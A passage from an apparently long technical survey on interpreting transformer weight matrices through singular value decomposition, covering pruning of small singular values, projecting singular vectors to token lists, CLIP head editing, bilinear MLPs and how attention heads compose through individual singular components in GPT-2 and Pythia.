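The results from LASER and from Staats and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because they concern different parts of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues removed only the smallest tenth of the singular values. LASER, at its most typical setting for GPT-J, kept only the top 1%, so it also removed thousands of components from the middle and upper parts of the spectrum. An improvement after that cut is very weak evidence about the smallest values in particular.

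Sharma and colleagues also picked the best of several hundred interventions by accuracy on one task, while Staats and colleagues measured perplexity on general text. The two papers agree on perplexity. LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training distribution from 4.8 to 5.0 when applied to MLP input matrices, and to 4.9 when applied to output matrices. Even on the chosen tasks, the loss rose in 6 of the 24 combinations. On Bios Gender, GPT-J's accuracy rose by 27 points, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20.

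Staats and colleagues offer a different reconciliation, based on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and removed a tenth of the singular values from all its matrices except the embeddings, before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth beforehand left the final accuracy within the error bars, but removing it afterwards made accuracy drop sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, which would explain why LASER could discard them from models that hadn't been fine-tuned. They also warn that truncating a model after alignment training might undo that training, though they didn't test this on an aligned model.

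The comparison is not entirely fair, because only a model that loses components before fine-tuning has a chance to repair the damage. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can recover from the loss, which could be true even if the components mattered all along. The paper's results on Pythia suggest that the components did matter, since removing the smallest singular values from its MLP matrices raised perplexity without any fine-tuning. The conference abstract makes the more modest claim that the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

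Even singular values that look perfectly random may matter to a network's accuracy. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues describe training two small image classifiers. One was trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy, while the other had its first two layers frozen at their random initial values and reached 46%. They then removed the components that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values in those two layers. The normal network's accuracy fell only to 50%, but the accuracy of the one with random layers fell to chance. After training, its later layers depended on the details of the random transformation, so removing parts of that transformation destroyed the signal they used.

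The size of a singular value is a reasonable first guess at its importance, and removing the largest ones consistently does the most damage. Below those, size is a less reliable guide. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* compressed Llama 2 7B to 80% of its parameters and found that a mask that could keep any singular values beat one restricted to the largest on every dataset, even though keeping the largest minimizes the error in the weights.

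## Do individual singular vectors have readable meanings?

A singular value measures how strongly a component acts, but we have to interpret the component's singular vectors to learn what it does. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture proposed a method that takes little computation and turns each singular vector into a list of words. They tried it on GPT-2 models and concluded that most of the leading singular vectors have clear meanings.

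### From a singular vector to a list of tokens

The method extends an earlier one called the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. A singular vector on the residual-stream side of a weight matrix has as many entries as the stream, so the unembedding can translate it too. The steps are:

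1. Choose a matrix: the OV matrix of an attention head, or the input or output matrix of an MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Take a singular vector on the side that faces the residual stream. For an MLP input matrix this is a read direction $v_k$, and for an MLP output matrix it is a write direction $u_k$. An OV matrix faces the stream on both sides.
4. Take the dot product of that vector with each token's row $w_t$ of the unembedding. For a write direction, the score is $s_t = w_t \cdot u_k$.
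5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, read the bottom as well.

The procedure needs no text and can be done without running the model. For an OV matrix, the list for $u_k$ shows which tokens the head promotes, and the list for $v_k$ shows roughly which tokens it responds to.

Most of Millidge and Black's examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In one head of layer 22, successive singular vectors gave lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had lists about places, plus one about computer operating systems. A third head had lists about cold weather, rain, the undead and dogs, which have little in common. Some heads gave lists of punctuation or nothing recognisable. The two ends of a list usually held related words, and occasionally opposites,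 such as fire and ice.

The first singular vector was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens at one end of its list and the rarest at the other. Brown found something similar when applying the SVD to image classifiers. The top direction was systematically harder to interpret, and in one network it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture that many classes share. So the component with the largest singular value may be the least informative about what a head specialises in.

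As a control, Millidge and Black ran the procedure on random Gaussian matrices and saw no related words. The unembedding therefore doesn't turn every direction into a list of related words.

### Hand labels and GPT-3 labels

Millidge and Black then spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, taking the first 40 singular vectors of the MLP input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. They counted a vector as interpretable if around 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and they rejected lists that clearly mixed several themes. The share of interpretable vectors rose with depth. Across the 40 positions, it was low for the first vector, highest in the middle and lower again towards the fortieth.

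To cover more models, they had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They first prompted it to say what most of the words in a list had in common, then to judge whether the proposed answer was right. About 70 to 80% of directions passed both steps, which was the requirement for counting as interpretable. The share rose from around 40 to 50% in early layers to 80 to 90% in late ones.

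The human and GPT-3 labels agree on how interpretability varies with network depth, but not on how it varies with position in the spectrum. In GPT-3's labels, the first vector is about as interpretable as the rest, and there is no decline over the first 30, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it includes a worked example that describes a list of very common tokens ("the", "and", "a", "in" and so on) as mostly prepositions. Such a list is typical of the first singular vector, and the human labellers counted it as meaningless. They also labelled ten more directions further down the spectrum, where a decline would be easier to see.

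Neither set of labels gives a reliable rate. The people who proposed the method did the human labelling, and they found their own labels debatable enough that they sometimes preferred GPT-3's. GPT-3 tended to give themes to lists that had none, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. We also don't know how often GPT-3 would accept a list from a random matrix, so the 70 to 80% figure has no baseline.

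Millidge and Black also argue that singular vectors are easier to read than neurons. When they projected the output weights of individual neurons in the same way, most of the lists mixed unrelated themes, and they thought the published examples of readable neurons were cherry-picked. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, says that individual neurons often promote related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". To settle this, researchers would need to score neurons and singular vectors blind, by the same standard.

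### Early layers and QK matrices

In the first few layers of GPT-2 medium, most singular vectors were unreadable. The readable ones often reflected grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, and fragments of words. The early layers may do less with meaning, but the unembedding may also be unsuitable for interpreting their vectors, since the model applies it only after the last layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* identifies this mismatch as the main limitation of every method that projects internal vectors to the vocabulary.

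Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured the mismatch between a direction's token list and its effect on the logits in Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They used SVD on blocks of columns from the attention-output and MLP output matrices to find write directions, then added each direction to the residual stream. They compared the resulting changes in the logits with the scores obtained by applying the unembedding directly to the direction. If the token list accurately predicted the direction's effect, both would rank the tokens in the same order.

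For the MLP directions, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers. It reached 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24 (counting from zero) and 0.91 in the last layer, where only the final normalisation separates the MLP from the unembedding. For the attention directions, it ranged from 0 to 0.53 in the first six layers and was 0.75 in the last. In an early MLP of this model, a write direction's token list barely predicts which tokens the direction ends up promoting, even if the list looks coherent, because later layers transform the signal before it reaches the unembedding.

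The method also did much worse on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that the QK matrix deals mostly with syntax and position. For example, a head that attends to the previous token does so whatever that token is, which a list of words can't express. They didn't test this explanation. If they're right, some singular vectors have a clear function but no readable list of words.

### What a token list can hide

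A coherent list of top tokens may describe only a small part of a vector. When Millidge and Black translated a vector's top tokens back into a direction, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original vector, so it accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

The unembedding also amplifies some directions more than others. If its singular values are $s_i$, its directions in the residual stream are $q_i$, and $a_i$ is the pattern of logits that each direction produces, then the scores for a write direction $u$ are

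$$W_U\, u = \sum_i s_i\,(q_i \cdot u)\, a_i .$$

Suppose that 10% of $u$'s squared length lies along a direction with $s = 10$, and the other 90% along a direction with $s = 1$. The first part contributes $10\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.2$ to the scores and the second $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, so the list would mostly describe the first part, even though it makes up only 10% of the squared length. This matters because the weakly amplified directions also affect predictions, as Xu found.

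The directions that the unembedding strongly amplifies may also give a head's token list its theme. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding alone and finds that its singular vectors group the vocabulary by topic, language or function. A head's write direction that leans towards one of these vectors would produce a readable list because of that overlap. Comparing the head with random Gaussian matrices doesn't control for this, because their singular vectors lean no more towards the amplified directions than towards any others.

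A stricter control would use random combinations of the same head's write directions. If those gave equally readable lists, the theme would belong to the head's output as a whole rather than to particular singular vectors. This is a real possibility for heads with many similar singular values, because their singular vectors are unstable.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids the problem by interpreting the whole subspace at once. It centres and normalises each token's unembedding vector, projects it onto the subspace that a head's weight matrix spans, and ranks tokens by the length of the projection. This score is $\lVert P \hat w_t \rVert$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace and $\hat w_t$ is the processed vector. Rotating the singular vectors within the subspace leaves the score unchanged. However, the method gives only one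 token list per weight matrix for each head and doesn't divide the subspace into components.

### Deleting one component

A singular vector can have a readable meaning even if the model makes little use of it. The model may rarely produce inputs along the component's read direction, or what the component writes may have little effect on later layers. Millidge and Black tested whether individual components affect the output by subtracting a single component $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ from a matrix. They deleted a component whose top tokens were about fire from a head in layer 22, and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other components of the same head, and it rose when they deleted the component associated with ice.

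For an OV matrix, the deletion changes the head's output at position $i$ by $-\sigma_k \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_k \cdot x_j)\, u_k$. Leaving aside later layers and the final normalisation, the logit of token $t$ then changes by

$$-\,\sigma_k \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_k \cdot x_j)\Big)(w_t \cdot u_k).$$

The last factor was bound to be large for "fire", because the component was identified by that word's place in the list. So the experiment mainly tests the middle factor, which measures whether the component was active on that prompt, and it was active with the right sign. This is useful evidence that the component took part in the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the component represents only fire.

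Millidge and Black found that deleting one component from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour much. They attributed this to the same processing being spread over many layers. A useful edit would require finding and removing several components together.

Interventions on a single direction can also mislead in the opposite way. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* gives an example from indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Replacing the activation along one direction in an MLP layer changed the predictions substantially, while replacing the whole layer's activation did not. The one-dimensional change had activated a normally dormant pathway. Deleting a component is a different operation, but this result shows that a large effect along one direction isn't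 enough to identify the mechanism the model normally uses.

Behaviour has matched the token lists at the level of whole heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied heads in a Pythia model that influence whether it recalls the true capital of a country or repeats a false one from the prompt. The heads' influence didn't carry over well to facts about other topics, and their singular vectors were largely about geography. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed this up in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, and found that the effect of such heads varies with the topic of the fact, more so in the larger model. This supports the idea that heads specialise, but it doesn't test whether the individual vectors within a head have separate meanings.

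### Attention heads in CLIP

The most thorough test of individual vectors so far used CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training places matching images and captions close together in a shared space, so any phrase can label a direction. This gives a far richer set of labels than a language model's tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder. With 16 heads per layer and 64 components per head, this gave 4,096 write directions.

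One method describes each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database with over a million entries. The algorithm starts with the phrase closest to the vector, subtracts that phrase's contribution, and looks for the next phrase to match the remainder. It also favors phrases similar to those already chosen, which keeps the explanation coherent. One vector was described by several shades and examples of red, another by winter scenes, and another by beaches and surfing in California. A vector in an earlier layer combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs.

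Gentile and colleagues compared this with taking the phrases closest to the vector, as Millidge and Black did with tokens. The closest phrases were highly coherent, but together they reconstructed the vector poorly, and adding more of them barely helped. Phrases that all resemble one vector tend to resemble one another, so some of the coherence comes from the selection rule. An algorithm that optimised reconstruction alone matched the vectors well, but with phrases that had little to do with each other. We would expect this trade-off if many of the vectors are mixtures.

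No method fully reconstructed all the vectors, even with 50 phrases. Still, when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's singular vectors with the reconstructions, the model's accuracy on several image-classification tasks hardly changed.

The researchers also edited the model by changing its singular values. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds shown on backgrounds that may not match their natural habitat, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. A language model rated how closely the phrases for each of the 4,096 directions related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of the related directions to zero. On three other datasets, they rescaled singular values according to how relevant each direction's phrases were to the task. The random edits in the table deleted or rescaled components without regard to their phrases.

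| Accuracy (%) | Original | Random edit | Edit guided by phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flowers 102 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the labels are at least partly accurate, since deleting the same number of components at random made the model slightly worse. It is weaker evidence that working with individual singular vectors helps, because an earlier method had already reached 81.8% accuracy overall and 68.0% in the worst group by labeling whole heads from their activations and deleting those related to backgrounds. Splitting the heads into components raised these figures by 0.9 and 2.6 points.

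The gains elsewhere were small. After an edit against unsafe content, unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image in the top ten 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. For unsafe image queries, the rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained for this purpose scored 46.3% on text queries and 62.3% on image queries.

Fine-tuning allows a test in which the expected meanings are known in advance. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of flowers, pets or birds, and took the SVD of the change in each OV matrix. A language model judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new subject, with labels such as "alpine flowers" and "english bulldog". Fine-tuning barely changed the singular vectors of the full matrices.

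Here too, explanations were less coherent and less accurate in earlier layers. Gentile and colleagues suggest that these layers represent simpler visual properties, for which ConceptNet has few phrases, and that the final projection fits them less well. The method subtracts the average embedding of a large image dataset to align images with text, so their description of it as data-free is not entirely accurate.

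### The nonlinearity inside an MLP

Each component of an OV matrix both reads from and writes to the residual stream. An MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$, so a nonlinear function $f$ separates the reading from the writing. Each component of $W_{\text{in}}$ reads a direction of the stream and writes a pattern across thousands of neurons, and $f$ then acts on the sum of these patterns. For example, if $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and one component sends 1 to a neuron while another sends −1, the neuron would output 1 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone, but it outputs 0 when both are active. The effect of a component therefore depends on which others are active.

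In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat the singular components of MLP matrices as the natural units of the layer. They call each component a detector–effector unit because one singular vector detects a pattern and controls how strongly the unit writes the other vector. They also introduce a measure of each unit's causal contribution to a prediction. In the GPT-2 family, their method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train an auxiliary model.

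An SVD takes far less computation than training another network. This is a practical advantage, but it would hold whatever the components meant, so it doesn't show that they are the right units. Faithfulness to the weights doesn't show this either, because the SVD of any matrix, even a random one, reproduces it exactly. The causal measure could distinguish useful units from arbitrary ones if it were used to compare SVD with other ways of splitting the same matrices.

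Another option is to include the nonlinearity and compute a separate linear map for each input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) finds a map that closely reproduces the model's output for a given input, then decodes the map's singular vectors into tokens. The result explains a single prediction and doesn't describe the weights in general.

One can also change the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study MLPs in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the input, $(p_a \cdot x)(r_a \cdot x)$, and applies no other nonlinear function. Choose an output direction, and let $c_a$ be the weight with which neuron $a$ contributes to it. The layer's output in that direction is

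$$\sum_a c_a\,(p_a \cdot x)(r_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12 \sum_a c_a \big(p_a r_a^\top + r_a p_a^\top\big).$$

Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

This is exact for every input. The eigenvectors don't interact, so one can study each term separately and drop those with small eigenvalues.

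In a model trained to recognise handwritten digits, few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large. The top eigenvectors resembled pen strokes, such as the horizontal bar of a 5. These eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear model on a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which the label depends on whether an image resembles a hidden target image or its negative. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, at 0.19 compared with 0.02 for the next, and its eigenvector computed the image's similarity to the target.

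The language experiments used three small bilinear transformers, with output directions taken from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent activations as combinations of a few learned features. Predictions of a feature's activation from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the actual activation, counting only inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

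Even exact eigenvectors needn't correspond to single concepts. Take a layer that computes the product of two features, $x_1 x_2$, so that it responds only when both are present:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The symmetric matrix that computes the product of two features has their sum and difference as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a circuit that reverses sentiment after words like "not", with two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature by itself activated both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancelled out, while adding a negation activated the positive one strongly. Together, the two eigenvectors explain the computation well, but each mixes sentiment with negation, so someone who read them one at a time might dismiss both as meaningless.

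Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, and they warn that eigenvectors aren't guaranteed to have a single meaning. In deeper models, the analysis also needs meaningful output directions, and the autoencoders that supply them depend on data. The exact analysis doesn't transfer to standard MLPs, so bilinear layers would have to replace them. Pearce and colleagues measured equal loss with bilinear layers for the same training time and slightly worse loss for the same amount of data.

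### Whole matrices and blocks of columns

Manvi and Tajreen's main experiment asks whether the SVD of a whole matrix is even the right one to take. They cut each matrix of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns, typically 512 wide, and took the top two singular components of each block. For the resulting write directions $u$, they measured the average share of the layer's actual output $h$ that lies along $u$, less the share along a random direction $\tilde u$:

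$$L(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(h \cdot u)^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(h \cdot \tilde u)^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right].$$

They compared the average score with that of an equal number of singular vectors from the whole matrix.

| Layer | MLP output, blocks | MLP output, whole | Attention output, blocks | Attention output, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
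| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

In most layers, directions from blocks captured several times as much of the output as directions from the whole matrix. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single global SVD summarises the matrix poorly for real inputs.

There are reasons for caution about the study itself, which comes from Aquin Labs, a small company, and covers one model and 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. All 182 matrices passed the paper's tests, but the software tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best passing trial. Two of the seven matrix types failed in their original form and passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with versions adjusted using activations. The test of whether a direction affects the logits as predicted required only a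 rank correlation of 0.05 or a similarly small overlap in the top tokens, and its results didn't count in the first six layers.

The comparison also favours blocks for a geometric reason. Singular vectors of one matrix are perpendicular, so the shares of the output they capture can't add up to more than one. Directions from different blocks can be nearly parallel and capture the same part of the output repeatedly. With the default settings, each average covers 36 directions for an MLP output matrix and 8 for an attention-output matrix. The average share for perpendicular directions is therefore at most 1/36 (0.028) for an MLP output matrix and 1/8 (0.125) for an attention-output matrix. Nearly all the block scores in the table are above these limits, which is possible only if the directions overlap.

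For the attention-output matrices, one can correct for this. At layer 6, eight perpendicular directions from the whole matrix, with an average score of 0.097, together capture about 78% of the output. In a separate experiment, Manvi and Tajreen found that eight block directions jointly reconstruct 79% at the same layer. The corresponding figures for the whole matrix and the blocks are 64% and 62% at layer 0, 72% and 76% at layer 12, and 44% and 43% at layer 25. The search over block widths may have changed the number of directions in some layers, but on these figures the two methods capture almost the same amount of the output. They divide it differently among individual vectors, and the share along each vector can't show which division is more meaningful. Manvi and Tajreen don't label their directions.

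## How do attention heads pass information through a few singular directions?

A direction that a head writes to the residual stream matters only if something later in the model reads it. This suggests that we can find meaningful singular components by looking for later heads that read from the directions an earlier head writes to, as well as by translating the components into words.

### Query, key and value composition

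Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for a later head to use an earlier head's output. The earlier head adds vectors of the form $W_{OV}^{(1)} x$ to the stream, and the later head can read them when it computes its queries, keys or values:

- In query composition, the earlier head changes what the current position looks for. The relevant product is $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$.
- In key composition, it changes which queries a position matches. The product is $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$.
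- In value composition, it changes what the later head copies. The product is $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on key composition. If the text so far is "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A to the B and predicts another B. This works because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about A to the position of B, so the induction head's key at B matches a query for A.

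To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues take the Frobenius norm of the product and divide it by the norms of the two matrices:

$$C(W_2, W_1) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F}.$$

This composition score is zero if the later head ignores everything the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed one. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found significant composition only between one previous-token head and the induction heads, and only through the keys. They have since reported that a software bug affected their diagram of the scores, and added a corrected one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked key composition in other small models during training, and found that the induction heads' scores with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads fell in the later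 stages.

### Why the composition score is noisy

The score works much less well on GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) calculated it for pairs of heads already known to interact and found that these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

The SVD helps to explain why. Let $u_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the earlier head's write directions and singular values, and let $r_i$ and $\tau_i$ be the directions the later head reads and their singular values. As the forum post *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* shows, the norm of the product depends only on these, which gives

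$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tau_i^2\, \sigma_j^2\, (r_i \cdot u_j)^2}{\sum_i \tau_i^2\; \sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every write direction and every read direction. In GPT-2 small, the average covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, so one strong connection can have little effect on the score.

If all the singular values are equal and the two heads' directions are unrelated, each squared cosine averages 1/768 and the score is about 0.036. Making one write direction coincide exactly with one read direction raises the score only to about 0.039. Trained heads' scores differ for many other reasons, so a rise this small is hard to notice. The rise would be even smaller if the shared direction had a small singular value.

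Even two heads with 64 equal singular values and exactly the same subspace would score only 0.125. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a tighter denominator, which the forum post describes. They multiply the two matrices' singular values together in order of size, largest with largest and so on, then take the square root of the sum of the squared products. The same two heads would then score 1. This makes the scale easier to read, but the numerator still adds up all 4,096 pairs.

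### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues split the earlier head into its singular components and calculate a score for each one. For component $j$, the singular value cancels:

$$C_j = \frac{\lVert W_2\, u_j \rVert}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}, \qquad C^2 = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\, C_j^2 .$$

The second equation shows differences between components that the whole-head score averages out. In the example above, the component with the shared direction scores 0.125, while the others score about 0.036. A component with a small singular value can score as high as one with a large singular value.

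They tested this on indirect object identification because Kevin Wang and colleagues had, in 2022, mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for it. In the earlier example, where John gives a drink to Mary, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass this information to inhibition heads through value composition. The inhibition heads then reduce the mover heads' attention to "John" through query composition, and the mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

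Merullo and colleagues write 8.6 for head 6 in layer 8, and 8.6.2 for that head's component 2. They count from zero, so 8.6.2 has the third-largest singular value in its head. The composition score of 8.6.2 with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's 64 components. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically less than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, also had one dominant component each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which scored far higher with the inhibition heads than its other components did. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

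A high score shows that one head could read what another writes, but not that the model relies on it. So Merullo and colleagues deleted components one at a time and measured an "inhibition score", which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring component usually reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. These reductions are fairly large for a single component, since the other three inhibition heads remained intact.

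They also kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring component, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. So for this task, a component's match with a later head was a much better guide to its importance than its singular value.

### Switching which name the model avoids

A single component writes along only one line, so researchers can vary its output along that line and observe the effect. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of component 8.10.1's write direction. They tested 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

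Moving the output one way along the line made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. So the direction represents position in the text rather than the names themselves. Since the intervention replaced everything the head would have written, the signal couldn't have come from the names it attended to. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. Adding vectors from the two-dimensional duplicate-token subspace at the position of one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, also changed which name the mover head avoided.

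Interventions along one direction can activate pathways that the model normally leaves dormant, as in the MLP example described earlier. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal in the inhibition subspaces between pairs of prompts that differed only slightly. This reduced the model's preference for the original name by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. On the same measures, a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, who described the dormant-pathway illusion, had scored −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for the task had scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions found from the weights did nearly as well as the optimised one, which is good evidence that the model normally uses them.

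The same kind of channel appears in Pythia-160m, where inhibition head 6.6 acts mainly through one component. Adding the fully trained model's component to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### Recalling an item from a list

Inhibition heads are also active on web text, where they often attend from a comma in a list to the items already mentioned, which would help the model avoid repeating them. Merullo and colleagues designed a "laundry list" task to test how well this mechanism works with more than two candidates. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then gives the order of purchase for all but one, which the model has to name. If the list is a pencil, a cup and an apple, and the second sentence mentions the cup and the apple, the answer is "pencil". They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

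GPT-2 small gets less accurate as the list of objects grows, and it tends to name the last object whether or not that is correct. Changing one inhibition component could direct the mover head to the first or last object, but not to every object in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried 21 values for each component, giving 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most in each case.

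The space divided into regions by position in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each additional object occupied a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up. Merullo and colleagues argue that this crowding causes errors, because a small change in the inhibition signal can then direct the mover head to the wrong object.

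They then set the three components to a region that matched the position of the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, but the gains shrank as the lists got longer. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

The intervention requires knowing the position of the correct answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to fix the model, but it helps show where the errors arise. With three objects, it removed more than half of the errors, so many of these errors probably arise because the model sets the wrong inhibition signal, not because the signal can't represent the right position. With eight objects, about half of the answers were wrong even with the chosen signal, as one would expect if the space is too crowded. But the mover head's attention is only one influence on the output, so crowding may not explain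 all the remaining errors.

Larger Pythia and OPT models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew longer, though more slowly. Merullo and colleagues don't rule out that scale could solve the problem, and they didn't test whether the larger models use the same mechanism.

### Finding new connections from the weights

The component scores can also suggest connections that nobody has studied. Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6, a component of an inhibition head, and recovered much of the known circuit without running the model. They judged the recovery by looking at which heads stood out.

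They then searched for other components that compose strongly with mover head 9.9. Component 8.3.0 scored highest, though earlier circuit analyses hadn't linked its head to copying. Deleting this component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so it seems to do something else. Given a noun and a later verb, head 8.3 put about 35% of its attention on the noun if it was a likely object of the verb (reading a book) and about 5% if it wasn't (eating a book). This suggests that it picks out relevant words for the mover head to copy. But when Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the component's write direction to the stream, the mover head's attention to those words changed inconsistently, rising from 9% to 12% on average.

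So a high score is a good reason to investigate a connection, but it is weak evidence of what the connection does or how much it matters. The Frobenius norm treats all input directions as equally likely, but real activations occur more often in some directions than others. Circuit tracing addresses this by following signals through singular components on actual prompts.

The scores are also harder to calculate for most recent language models. These use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so a head doesn't have a single QK matrix. Value composition doesn't have this problem.

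### Why key composition looks different

Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel for key composition. They scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5, and none stood out. They draw no general conclusion about how the three types of composition differ.

Previous-token heads do seem to connect to induction heads. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used another method to rank the heads that feed into each type of head in GPT-2 small. Among the inputs to induction heads, the method found a previous-token head in 98% of cases, and the highest-ranked one had a median rank of 4. The connection probably needs many directions. An inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, which takes one number. A previous-token head has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, so its signal may be spread over much of its 64-dimensional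 output. Scoring components individually would then give many moderate scores and no outlier.

### Comparing whole subspaces with the projection kernel

For a connection of this kind, it makes more sense to compare everything one head can write with everything another can read. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira do this with principal angles. Take the two unit vectors, one from each subspace, that are closest to each other, and call the angle between them $\theta_1$. Then find the closest pair among the vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until no dimensions remain. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases for two $m$-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. The projection kernel is the sum of their squares:

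$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (r_i \cdot u_j)^2 .$$

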